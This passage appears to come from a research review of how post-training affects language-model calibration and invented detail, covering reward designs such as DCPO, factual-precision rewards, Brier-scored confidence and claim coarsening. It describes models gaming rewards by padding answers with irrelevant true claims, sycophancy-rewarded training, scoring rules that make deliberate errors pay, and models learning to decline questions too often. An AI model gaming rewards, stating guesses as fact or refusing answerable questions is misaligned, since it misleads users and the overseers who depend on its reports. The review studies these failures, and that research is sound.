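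The overconfidence figures need some caution. The paper's formula for overconfidence adds up only some of the gaps that make up ECE, so the result should never be larger than ECE. But for token probabilities after training, overconfidence is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. The researchers may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone. If so, those answers became worse calibrated while the model as a whole improved. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows the effect of further training, not of RLVR on a base model.

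Ma and colleagues explain the rise in confidence with an argument like the two-answer example. Average accuracy increases linearly with the probability of a correct solution, so a model can maximize it by putting all its probability on one correct solution. A model that divided its probability among several correct solutions would be just as accurate, although Ma and colleagues present the first case as the only optimum. This matters little for a short factual question with one right answer.

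They also prove that improving accuracy and improving calibration can require opposite changes to an overconfident model. If its more confident solutions are right more often, making right solutions more likely also raises its average confidence, which is already too high. This may be why methods that combine accuracy and calibration in one reward tend to lose accuracy.

Their own method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), keeps the two goals apart. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a separator, then a confidence number. The right-or-wrong reward changes only how the model writes the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward changes only how it chooses the number. That second reward is higher the closer the number comes to a target, which combines the success rate for all eight solutions with the result of the particular solution:

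$$\text{target} = \lambda \times \text{group accuracy} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{own result}$$

If six of the eight solutions are right and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a right solution and 0.375 for a wrong one. Using the group's accuracy makes the target depend less on the luck of a single attempt, and using the solution's own result rewards the model for recognising its mistakes.

DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. Removing the separation between the two goals lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. On three programming tests, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

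The target still gives the model some incentive to overstate its confidence. If the model can't tell its right solutions from its wrong ones, it does best by always stating 0.875, the more common target, even though only 75% of the solutions are right.

### An attempt to isolate sycophancy

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested a reward that deliberately favored wrong answers. Qwen3 8B earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer that Sahoo had planted and lost 1 point for contradicting it. It also earned 0.2 points for hedging and up to 0.5 points for confident wording. Another copy of the model received ordinary supervised fine-tuning on trivia.

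Despite the paper's title, calibration hardly changed. On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.103 after sycophancy training. The sycophantic model's ECE did not differ significantly from the starting model's (p = 0.38) or the fine-tuned model's (p = 0.41). With a correction fitted afterwards, ECE was 0.060 for the starting model, 0.037 for the fine-tuned model and 0.042 for the sycophantic model.

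The training lasted only 750 steps, so it may have been too weak to matter. Before it began, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled replies. Longer training could have a larger effect, but this result doesn't support the claim that rewarding agreement ruins calibration. It also gives no sign that fine-tuning on correct trivia answers does much harm.

### How much of the blame belongs to preferences

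None of these experiments measures how much of the lost calibration comes from preference data. Post-training as a whole clearly makes token probabilities less reliable, and the results from the three Mistral models suggest that the preference stage in particular contributes. But maximizing any reward can concentrate probability on a few answers, even when the reward depends only on correctness. Most of the concentration could therefore come from the optimization itself, with raters' preferences affecting which answers become more likely.

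Raters' preferences can still add to overconfidence. Reward models that give higher scores to answers stated with high confidence, even when those answers are worse, reward overconfidence directly, while a correctness checker does not. To measure this effect, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same algorithm, one on raters' choices and the other on choices that always favour the correct answer. If both copies moved equally far from the starting model, any additional overconfidence in the first would come from the raters' choices.

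### Why poor calibration is not evidence of unsupported detail

A model can have badly calibrated probabilities without adding unsupported detail. Suppose it answers every birthday question with only the year, assigns that year a probability of 99.9%, and is right 80% of the time. It is overconfident by about 20 points, but it never names a day. A model with well-calibrated probabilities can still state a guess as fact.

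Multiple-choice tests can't distinguish these cases, because the options fix the level of detail and the model can't give a less exact answer. The GPT-4 plots, the comparison of six open models and Sahoo's experiment all have this limitation.

Wording can also change independently of the probabilities. Zhou and colleagues found that RLHF models used strengtheners more often than hedges even at the maximum temperature. OpenAI, by contrast, warned that GPT-4 could hedge excessively on harmless requests after RLHF, even though its token probabilities had become overconfident.

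ChatGPT's answers about Mark Bils don't look like preference collapse either. It gave three different dates, so its probability was still spread over several days. If training had concentrated that probability on 22 March, the model would have given that unsupported date every time, and a consistency check would have missed the guess.

Nakkiran and colleagues' method could test for unsupported detail more directly. Their theory allows any grouping of answers, so researchers could group sampled birth dates once by exact day and once by year, before and after preference training. If the tuned model gave exact days more often for people whose exact birth date its samples had rarely agreed on before training, the added detail would be unsupported, regardless of any change in its ECE.

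## Changing the reward: checked claims and scored confidence

In the birthday calculation, the exact date earned a higher reward than the year because raters caught too few errors. A developer can try to fix this by having raters check more facts, by replacing their judgement with an automatic check of each claim, or by having the model state its confidence as a number and scoring that number. All of these take more work than asking someone which answer looks better, and each creates new incentives.

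### Telling raters to check

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the instructions that raters followed for one of Nvidia's preference datasets. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers. They had to put correctness second only to following the request, and to search the internet when they were unsure of a fact. When a question had no definite answer, they had to prefer the response that expressed uncertainty. If only one answer was correct, they had to rate it "much better".

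For a question about Mark Bils's birthday, these rules help only if the rater looks up the date. The rule about uncertainty doesn't apply because the question has a definite answer, and under another rule, incomplete answers count as less correct than complete ones. A rater who doesn't search could therefore follow the instructions and still choose "22 March 1958" over "1958". If the rater finds the true date, they should choose "1958" by the widest margin on the scale.

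Some of the worked examples also reward answers for giving more information, although under the guidelines, raters should penalize irrelevant extra information and pick the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. In a comparison of two correct accounts of photosynthesis, the longer one wins partly because it "gives additional facts", and an answer about renewable energy wins for a similar reason.

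Before filtering, the raters agreed only moderately (0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs without a clear winner, which raised agreement to 0.878. But agreement doesn't measure how many errors the raters caught. If four raters accept a false date and the fifth looks it up and finds the error, this filter could discard the fifth rater's judgement because it differs from the others.

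Expertise and tools may help people notice errors, but they don't guarantee it. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, students who could run each program still accepted almost half of the wrong ones after the model's training. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two of the team's own researchers independently labelled the same 300 factual claims and agreed on only 78%. The Penn State experiment found that checking tools made people more sceptical of a chatbot, but a sceptical reader may doubt true claims as well as false ones. Running the planted-error test with and without a tool would show how much the tool raises the detection rate.

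### Rewarding supported claims

Software can check facts more cheaply than people can. It splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one, and uses a language model to assess whether the evidence supports it. The share of supported claims, called factual precision, can replace a rater's verdict as the reward.

Katherine Tian and colleagues introduced an early version in 2023. According to Amatya and colleagues, Tian's team scored a model's own answers with FActScore, an automatic fact-checker designed for biographies, and used DPO to train the model towards the higher-scoring ones. FLAME, published by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues in 2024, also changed the supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference training. For factual questions, it used the model's own answers as examples, because training on facts that are new to the model can lead it to make things up. It then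 ranked answers to factual questions by precision and answers to other requests by how well they followed instructions.

When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME, its gain in factual precision held up, with a score on biographies of 54.2 compared with the published 47.9. Their results did not support the claim that FLAME achieves this without reducing helpfulness, because the rebuilt model's answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of an ordinarily trained model, compared with the published 51.2%. The rebuilt version used a different judge and different reward models, which may explain some of the gap.

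Both early methods ranked a fixed collection of answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) instead checked the model's new answers throughout reinforcement learning. It used VeriScore, a checker that searches the web, and cut the checking time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The table shows averages over six tests for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the original model's.

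| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Reinforcement learning therefore improved precision without shortening answers or making the judge less likely to prefer them. On biographies, however, precision rose from 25.9% to only 47.1%, so the checker still found no support for more than half of the trained model's claims.

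### What precision leaves out

If the reward measures only precision, a model can raise its score by making fewer claims. An answer with one correct claim scores 100%, while an answer with fifty claims, one of them false, scores 98%. More accurate answers also tend to be shorter, because they leave out false statements, so DPO can train a model to favour short answers regardless of their accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore trained DPO only on pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

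For reinforcement learning, they proposed a reward with separate terms for precision, detail and relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

Here *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight on detail, and μ sets the weight on this preference. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also rewards detail, as Amatya and colleagues point out. If every claim is supported, the fraction is 1/2 for one claim and 10/11 for ten.

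Chen and colleagues trained the model with different combinations of these terms:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
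| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not produce short answers here, probably because the extra 1 already favours detail. Instead, the model raised its reward by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version identified him as an immigration attorney, stated that it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The detail term made this worse. It lowered the win rate with or without the preference term, although the rate stayed above 50% with the preference term and a small λ. The researchers left the detail term out of the reward for their main model.

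The detail term also restores part of the old incentive to guess. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported. With λ at 0, another claim raises the expected reward only if it has at least a 73% chance of being supported. With λ at 0.1, a chance of about 65% is enough. Adding a detail that is right 70% of the time therefore now raises the expected reward, though guessing a birthday with a 30% chance of being right still lowers it.

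In the experiment, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 alongside the preference term added about 15 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones per answer. Precision hardly changed, but unsupported claims rose by 57%. There were still fewer of them than in the original model's answers.

The preference term brings back a judge that doesn't check facts, though with little weight. In the same 40-claim answer, adding a false claim lowers the precision term by about 0.017. With μ at 0.1, the false claim would increase the total reward only if it raised the chance of winning the comparison by more than 17 percentage points. In an answer with only one other claim, it would lower the precision term by more than winning the comparison could add to the reward.

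Later methods combine similar reward terms. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the score of a preference reward model to its factual reward and subtracts points for length. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adds terms for detail and relevance, and also gives overly short answers as the reason. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the same trade-off but starts instead with a reward for covering the items on a rubric. To stop models from exploiting that reward, it requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct.

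More detailed answers also take more work to check, since the usual method checks each claim separately. In *EAVer*, Yu (2026) trained a checker to group related claims, search only when its confidence is low, and reuse the evidence it finds.

### A fixed charge for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, replaced the ratio with a sum in which every claim incurs the same charge, ε:

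$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \varepsilon)$$

With ε at 0.6, a supported claim (*z<sub>k</sub>* = 1) earns 0.4 points and an unsupported one (*z<sub>k</sub>* = 0) loses 0.6. A claim that is right with probability *p* therefore earns *p* − 0.6 on average, so the model should include it only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. If the model is 95% likely to be right about Bils's year of birth, giving it would earn 0.35 points on average. Guessing the exact day, with a 30% chance of being right, would lose 0.30. This rule is close to the threshold grading that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks.

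The charge does not push the model towards very short answers, because a likely claim earns the same amount however many others the answer contains. But when the charge, ε, was set too high, at 1, even a supported claim earned nothing, and the model became too conservative and left out more of the facts that a good answer should contain.

Liu and Wang's model, CURE, also gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1 and can drop claims below a chosen level before it writes the final answer. Precision rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on a set of long factual questions and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies.

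CURE's headline gain of 39.9% on biographies is a relative improvement over the 47.1% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Both methods started from Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored 45.7% in Liu and Wang's test and only 25.9% in the earlier one, so the two groups' measurements are not directly comparable. Each method gained about 20 percentage points over its own starting score.

On FactBench, a set of difficult questions taken from real conversations, CURE's stated confidence became better at separating supported claims from unsupported ones, with its score rising from 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. On biographies, the test closest to the question about Bils, that score fell slightly from 0.69 to 0.68, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang argue that the original model looked well calibrated on biographies only because it had low confidence in everything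 and was often wrong.

### The gains under a common test

Most methods for improving factual accuracy come with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues applied five of them to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the same tests and judges. None fully reproduced its published results, and none substantially improved on the untrained model. However, they ran each method only once, on a limited budget. Chen and colleagues' method, FactGRPO, received a tenth of its original training steps, so its poor result is weak evidence of how the full version would perform.

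The table shows how four of the methods affected answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. KnowRL and FAITH both reward a model for declining to answer when it doesn't know.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% |

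FactGRPO gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the untrained model. Its reward favours the right level of detail but discourages abstaining. If λ is 0 and we ignore the preference term, an answer without claims, such as "I don't know", earns 0 points, while a single claim with probability *p* of being supported earns *p*/2 on average. Guessing Bils's exact birthday would earn 0.15 points, and giving only the year would earn 0.475.

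Supervised fine-tuning may have caused most of the wrong answers, however. Accuracy on the short questions hardly changed between that stage and the end of reinforcement learning.

The model trained with FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers had almost no content. The training examples were short answers from question sets, and the model often replied to requests for a biography with a single word. Its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model.

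Irrelevant true claims were common even with methods that produced full answers. They appeared in roughly two fifths of long answers, and FactGRPO's reward rose as the number of these claims increased. When Amatya and colleagues excluded them, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. These figures are upper limits, because the automatic filter often removed claims that people considered relevant.

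Automatic checkers are also wrong more often when they reject a claim than when they accept one. On claims where two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. A model trained on these verdicts could therefore learn to leave out obscure facts that it knows, such as the birthday of someone with little coverage online.

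### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The rewards described so far depend on whether a claim belongs in an answer. Another approach lets the model make an uncertain claim but requires it to state the probability that the claim is right, and scores that probability. For this to work, the formula must be a proper scoring rule, which means the model scores best on average by reporting its true chance of being right.

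The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore minimizes its average penalty by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57, while stating 30% gives 0.21.

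The difference between the stated confidence and the outcome must be squared. If the penalty were the unsquared difference, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for an honest report of 30%, but only 0.30 for a report of 0%. PPO-C, the reward adjustment by Leng and colleagues, has a similar weakness.

### Rewarding accuracy and confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A model that honestly reports its chance of being right can expect

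$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

points, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The point for correctness matters here. If only the Brier penalty counted, the model could avoid it entirely by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, fail in this combination. The logarithmic score penalizes a confident error without limit, and an uncertain answer can lose so many points that a deliberate error scores higher. A model that gives its best answer and accurately reports a 30% chance of being right would average 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 points, while a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The honest answer scores higher on average only when its chance of being right exceeds about 65%.

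Even with the Brier score, this reward doesn't remove unsupported detail. A guess at Bils's birthday that has a 30% chance of being right, and is labelled "30%", earns 0.09 points on average. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0. The model would therefore still give a day, but with "30%" beside it.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B and questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two paragraphs. For some questions, the researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked evidence it needed. They also tested the trained models on six other question sets.

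| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE | Other tests: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 63.0%, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison with the right-or-wrong reward is a little unfair, since the model trained that way had never had to state its confidence before the test. But the separate model trained only to predict when the answers were right also did worse than RLCR, especially on unfamiliar questions.

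On datasets other than HotpotQA, RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) was still high, at 0.21. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Training on mathematics showed a similar pattern. Replacing the right-or-wrong reward with RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other tests. Adding a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR improved calibration further but reduced accuracy on the other tests from 50.9% to 43.8%.

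Most of the improvement came from the reward, and a smaller part came from having the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. On HotpotQA, asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward for such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The combined reward worked less well for long answers. When Liu and Wang added a Brier term to their reward for supported claims, about 95% of the model's stated confidences were above 0.9 after training. As training made more claims correct, high confidence became accurate for most of them, and the reward did little to encourage lower confidence in the exceptions. Answers to the same question also contained different claims, so differences in whether the claims were true overwhelmed differences in how accurately the model reported its confidence.

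They had more success with separate stages. Using DPO, they first trained the model on pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence, and then rewarded supported claims without changing how the model chose its confidence. On FactBench, this raised separation to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the best version of the combined reward. Ma and colleagues had also found that keeping accuracy and confidence separate worked better in mathematics.

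### Scoring confidence after the answer is fixed

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic score but prevented deliberate errors by generating each answer before the scored step. The model then stated a confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward applied only to that number. They treated reports of 0 and 10 as slightly less extreme to keep the penalty finite.

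They trained Llama 3 8B on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and tested it on two other sets without further training:

| Test | Before: accuracy, ECE, separation | After: accuracy, ECE, separation |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.1%, 0.346, 0.586 | 63.1%, 0.023, 0.859 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 50.7%, 0.448, 0.508 | 51.6%, 0.115, 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 68.6%, 0.282, 0.543 | 71.6%, 0.293, 0.639 |

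On TriviaQA, the model became much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones without losing accuracy. In the same comparison, PPO-M and PPO-C, two fixes that rely on a preference reward model, left ECE at 0.326 and 0.361, close to where it started. Checking answers against the truth therefore worked far better here than adjusting a reward model that couldn't check them.

The skill transferred well to medical questions but only partly to everyday reasoning, where separation improved but ECE did not. The method also worked on questions with several answers, where the model rated each one. On QAMPARI, a set of such questions, ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 after training on the same kind of question.

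### Matching confidence to consistency

A model can also learn to report how consistently it gives an answer, whether or not that answer is true. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, mainly trains for this. The model gives a confidence for each sentence, and the reward is higher when that confidence matches how well the sentence agrees with other sampled answers. ChatGPT's three dates for Bils would justify high confidence in the year and low confidence in the day.

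The method's "metacognitive feedback" adds a self-assessment. The model predicts what share of its sentences have a confidence that matches their consistency, and the researchers compare this prediction, *a*, with the measured share, *b*. If an answer's match between confidence and consistency is better than average, they multiply that part of its training signal by

$$1 + \left[1 - (a-b)^2\right]$$

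If the model predicts 80% and the true share is 60%, the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicts 100% and the true share is zero, the multiplier is 1. The model also gets smaller rewards for accuracy and for confidence that matches the truth, which discourage it from becoming consistent but wrong.

Training used 2,000 questions from one set, PopQA, and the table shows averages over ten sets. Faithfulness, the match between stated confidence and consistency, runs from 0 to 1. The Brier score compares the model's consistency with the truth, and lower is better.

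| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B, without self-assessment | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, with self-assessment | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

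Without the self-assessment, Qwen improved on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75, but its average fell slightly because it did worse on several other sets. With the self-assessment, faithfulness was at least 0.81 on every set for both models. Llama's results also show the limit of this target, because the self-assessment made the model's reports more faithful but made its consistency a worse guide to the truth.

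In a separate step, another language model turns the numbers into hedges that suit the topic and reader, so developers can change the wording without repeating the training.

### The costs of rewarding doubt

Rewards for declining to answer can teach a model to decline too often. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer and 1 for declining, and subtracts 1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability *p* of being right earns 3*p* − 1 points on average, so it beats declining only when *p* is above two thirds. On difficult questions, a model can do fairly well by always declining. Models learned to do this in Amatya and colleagues' runs with the learning rate from KnowRL's released code, and in runs that skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning. Other runs avoided this.

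Abstaining can also make a model look more accurate if the test ignores unanswered questions. FLAME answered fewer SimpleQA questions than the untrained model did. It was right on 21.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 18.1% for the untrained model, but their accuracy over all questions differed by at most 0.2 points.

Scoring confidence against the truth also requires known answers. Trivia and mathematics questions have them, but a request to explain why a factory closed may have many acceptable answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that open-ended text has no agreed definition of correctness or confidence. Checking each claim against the web needs no prepared answer but introduces the checker's own errors. Measuring consistency reduces the need for known answers, although Liu, Caciularu and colleagues still used them for part of their reward.

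An accurate confidence level is of little use to someone who copies a date and ignores the "30%" beside it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that users generally adjust their trust to how confident a model appears, and Zhou and colleagues' players learned to use accurate hedges when mistakes lost them points. But people may not choose to see such warnings. When Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' participants simply picked their favourite version of an answer, most chose one without its errors marked. If raters feel the same way about confidence levels, a later round of preference training could teach the model to stop giving them.

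Developers can use confidence scores without showing them. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. Liu and Wang's confidence threshold removes doubtful claims before the reader sees them. But if "He was born on 22 March 1958" counts as one claim with 30% confidence, the threshold deletes the year along with the day, even though the model's confidence in the year was 95%.

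## Answering only as precisely as the model knows

A model that is sure of the year but not the day can answer "1958" instead of hedging or saying "I don't know". This answer keeps the part the model knows and, unlike "probably 22 March 1958", shows that only the year is certain.

### Grading answers at several levels

Ordinary grading can't reward this behaviour if it marks "1958" wrong because the reference answer is "1 December 1958". Yona and colleagues therefore wrote a new kind of answer key, called GRANOLA, for 12,452 questions. Each question has several correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" they are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer is accurate if it matches any of them, and its informativeness is

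$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

where *i* is the position of the matching answer in the list. Wrong answers and abstentions score 0. With λ at 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea earns 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37.

They also proposed decoding with response aggregation (DRAG), a method for producing coarser answers. It samples several answers to a question and asks a language model to state what they have in common, or to say "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. Given ChatGPT's three dates for Mark Bils, it should produce "1958".

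With Google's PaLM 2-M, DRAG reduced wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. Telling the model that it could say "I don't know" reduced them about as much, but the model then abstained on 20% of questions, compared with 7% under DRAG. Correct but coarse answers made up 20% of the output with DRAG and 5% with the "I don't know" instruction. The often-quoted gain of nearly 20 points in accuracy comes from grading the same DRAG answers with the GRANOLA key instead of against only the most specific reference answer.

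The benefit was largest for little-known subjects, because ordinary accuracy fell steeply as subjects became more obscure while accuracy under GRANOLA levelled off. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from guessing. Coarse answers are easier to guess, so a model that has never encountered a person with a Russian-sounding name can still answer "Russia".

### A preference for detail without preference training

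Models may favour exact answers even if no rater has judged their answers. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested the Pythia models, which were trained only on a fixed collection of text. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation requires but assert only what they know.

The researchers took sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in" and replaced some of the names with invented ones. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, one classifier generally scored above 0.9 at telling real names from invented ones, where 0.5 is chance. Another could predict whether the model was about to complete the sentence with something specific or generic. The activations therefore contained information relevant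 to choosing a level of detail, but the models overwhelmingly favored specific completions even for invented people.

This supports Yona and colleagues' conjecture that models copy the formats of their training text, and it means preference training can't be the only source of unsupported detail. But some of the generic alternatives were phrases such as "a region in his country", which would rarely follow "was born in" in ordinary writing, so the models may have avoided them for stylistic reasons. A model can also recognize a name without having learned the person's birthday. ChatGPT apparently had some information about Bils and still got the day wrong.

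Some researchers have wanted models to prefer more detailed answers. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that older models such as BERT and GPT-2 preferred the more specific of two correct answers only about 60% of the time, and looked for ways to raise that figure.

### Choosing a level with a guarantee

DRAG has no setting for how often its answers may be wrong. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, developed a method that does:

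1. Llama 3 8B answers a question 100 times, and another language model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Starting with the most common answer, a language model adds the most similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the 100. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
3. A language model writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the rest.
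4. The researchers use questions with known answers to find how large a share the claim must cover to keep errors below a chosen limit.

If 40 of the 100 answers gave Bils's birthday as 22 March 1958, 30 gave 19 May and 30 gave 15 August, the claim "spring 1958" would cover 70 of them and "1958" would cover all of them. Bils was born in December, so only "1958" is true.

The guarantee takes the form

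$$P\big(R(\lambda) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where *R*(λ) is the error rate on new questions when each claim covers a share λ of the answers, ε is the error limit, and α is the accepted risk that the calibration questions were misleading. To choose λ, the method tests whether the calibration results rule out an error rate above ε. The guarantee concerns the average over similar questions, so it says nothing about any particular birthday.

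On SimpleQA, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range. But Jiang and colleagues tested error limits of 55% to 95%, so even the strictest guarantee allowed more than half of the answers to be wrong. They also report beating GPT-4o's 38.2% on this test with a much smaller model, but the comparison favors their method because they changed the grading to avoid penalizing vaguer answers.

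Asking Llama to be less specific worked poorly because it often replaced a name with "someone" or "something", whatever level of certainty the researchers requested. They then fine-tuned it on 3,770 of their own rewrites, and it followed the requested level more closely, even on biographies, which were not in its training data. When asked to be somewhat confident, it rewrote "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" as "born in the year 1994". When asked to be confident, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is vaguer than the year but useless to the reader and possibly false.

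### Coarsening long answers claim by claim

A biography can contain dozens of claims, each with a different chance of being right. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, therefore adjust each claim separately, a method they call selective abstraction. The model writes an answer, splits it into short claims and rates its confidence in each. If a claim falls below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of increasingly vague versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none, then joins the remaining claims into a new text. With a threshold of 85%, a model that was 30% confident in "22 March 1958", 35% in "March 1958" and 95% in "1958" would keep only the year.

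To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues estimate how many people or things a claim could describe:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number that fit the claim})}{\log(\text{number of that kind})}$$

The database Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

The experiments covered five models on biographies and other factual questions. Each method was scored by plotting the share of unsupported claims against the information retained and measuring the area under the curve, where less is better. Selective abstraction reduced this area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on the other questions compared with deleting doubtful claims, but by only 7% and 8% compared with asking the model to revise each doubtful claim freely. Much of the benefit therefore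 comes from working claim by claim, and less from the ordered series of vaguer versions.

Selective abstraction can leave many errors in place. In a small test, gpt-oss-120b wrote biographies of ten people, and a Wikipedia-based checker found no support for 81% of the claims. Selective abstraction at a threshold of 80% lowered this to 64% while retaining 76% of the information. The method can't correct a false claim that the model rates highly, and the checker may also reject true claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

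Developers can choose the threshold to meet a target error rate. For each claim in a calibration set, they find the lowest threshold at which the version that passes is correct. They then sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and pick one high enough for most claims. With 999 claims and a 10% target, they would use the 900th. In repeated tests, the average error rate came close to the target.

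The proof assumes that new claims are exchangeable with the calibration claims, which roughly means that their order carries no information. This is doubtful for real text, because claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. The error rate was also further from the target when the researchers calibrated on general questions and tested on biographies.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, offer a simpler version that keeps each claim, replaces it with a single coarser one, or omits it. On 2,280 prompts answered by GPT-5.4, their method raised the share of supported claims from 92.3% to 98.7% and kept 94% of the specificity by their measure. They describe their way of choosing thresholds as conservative but not a full guarantee.

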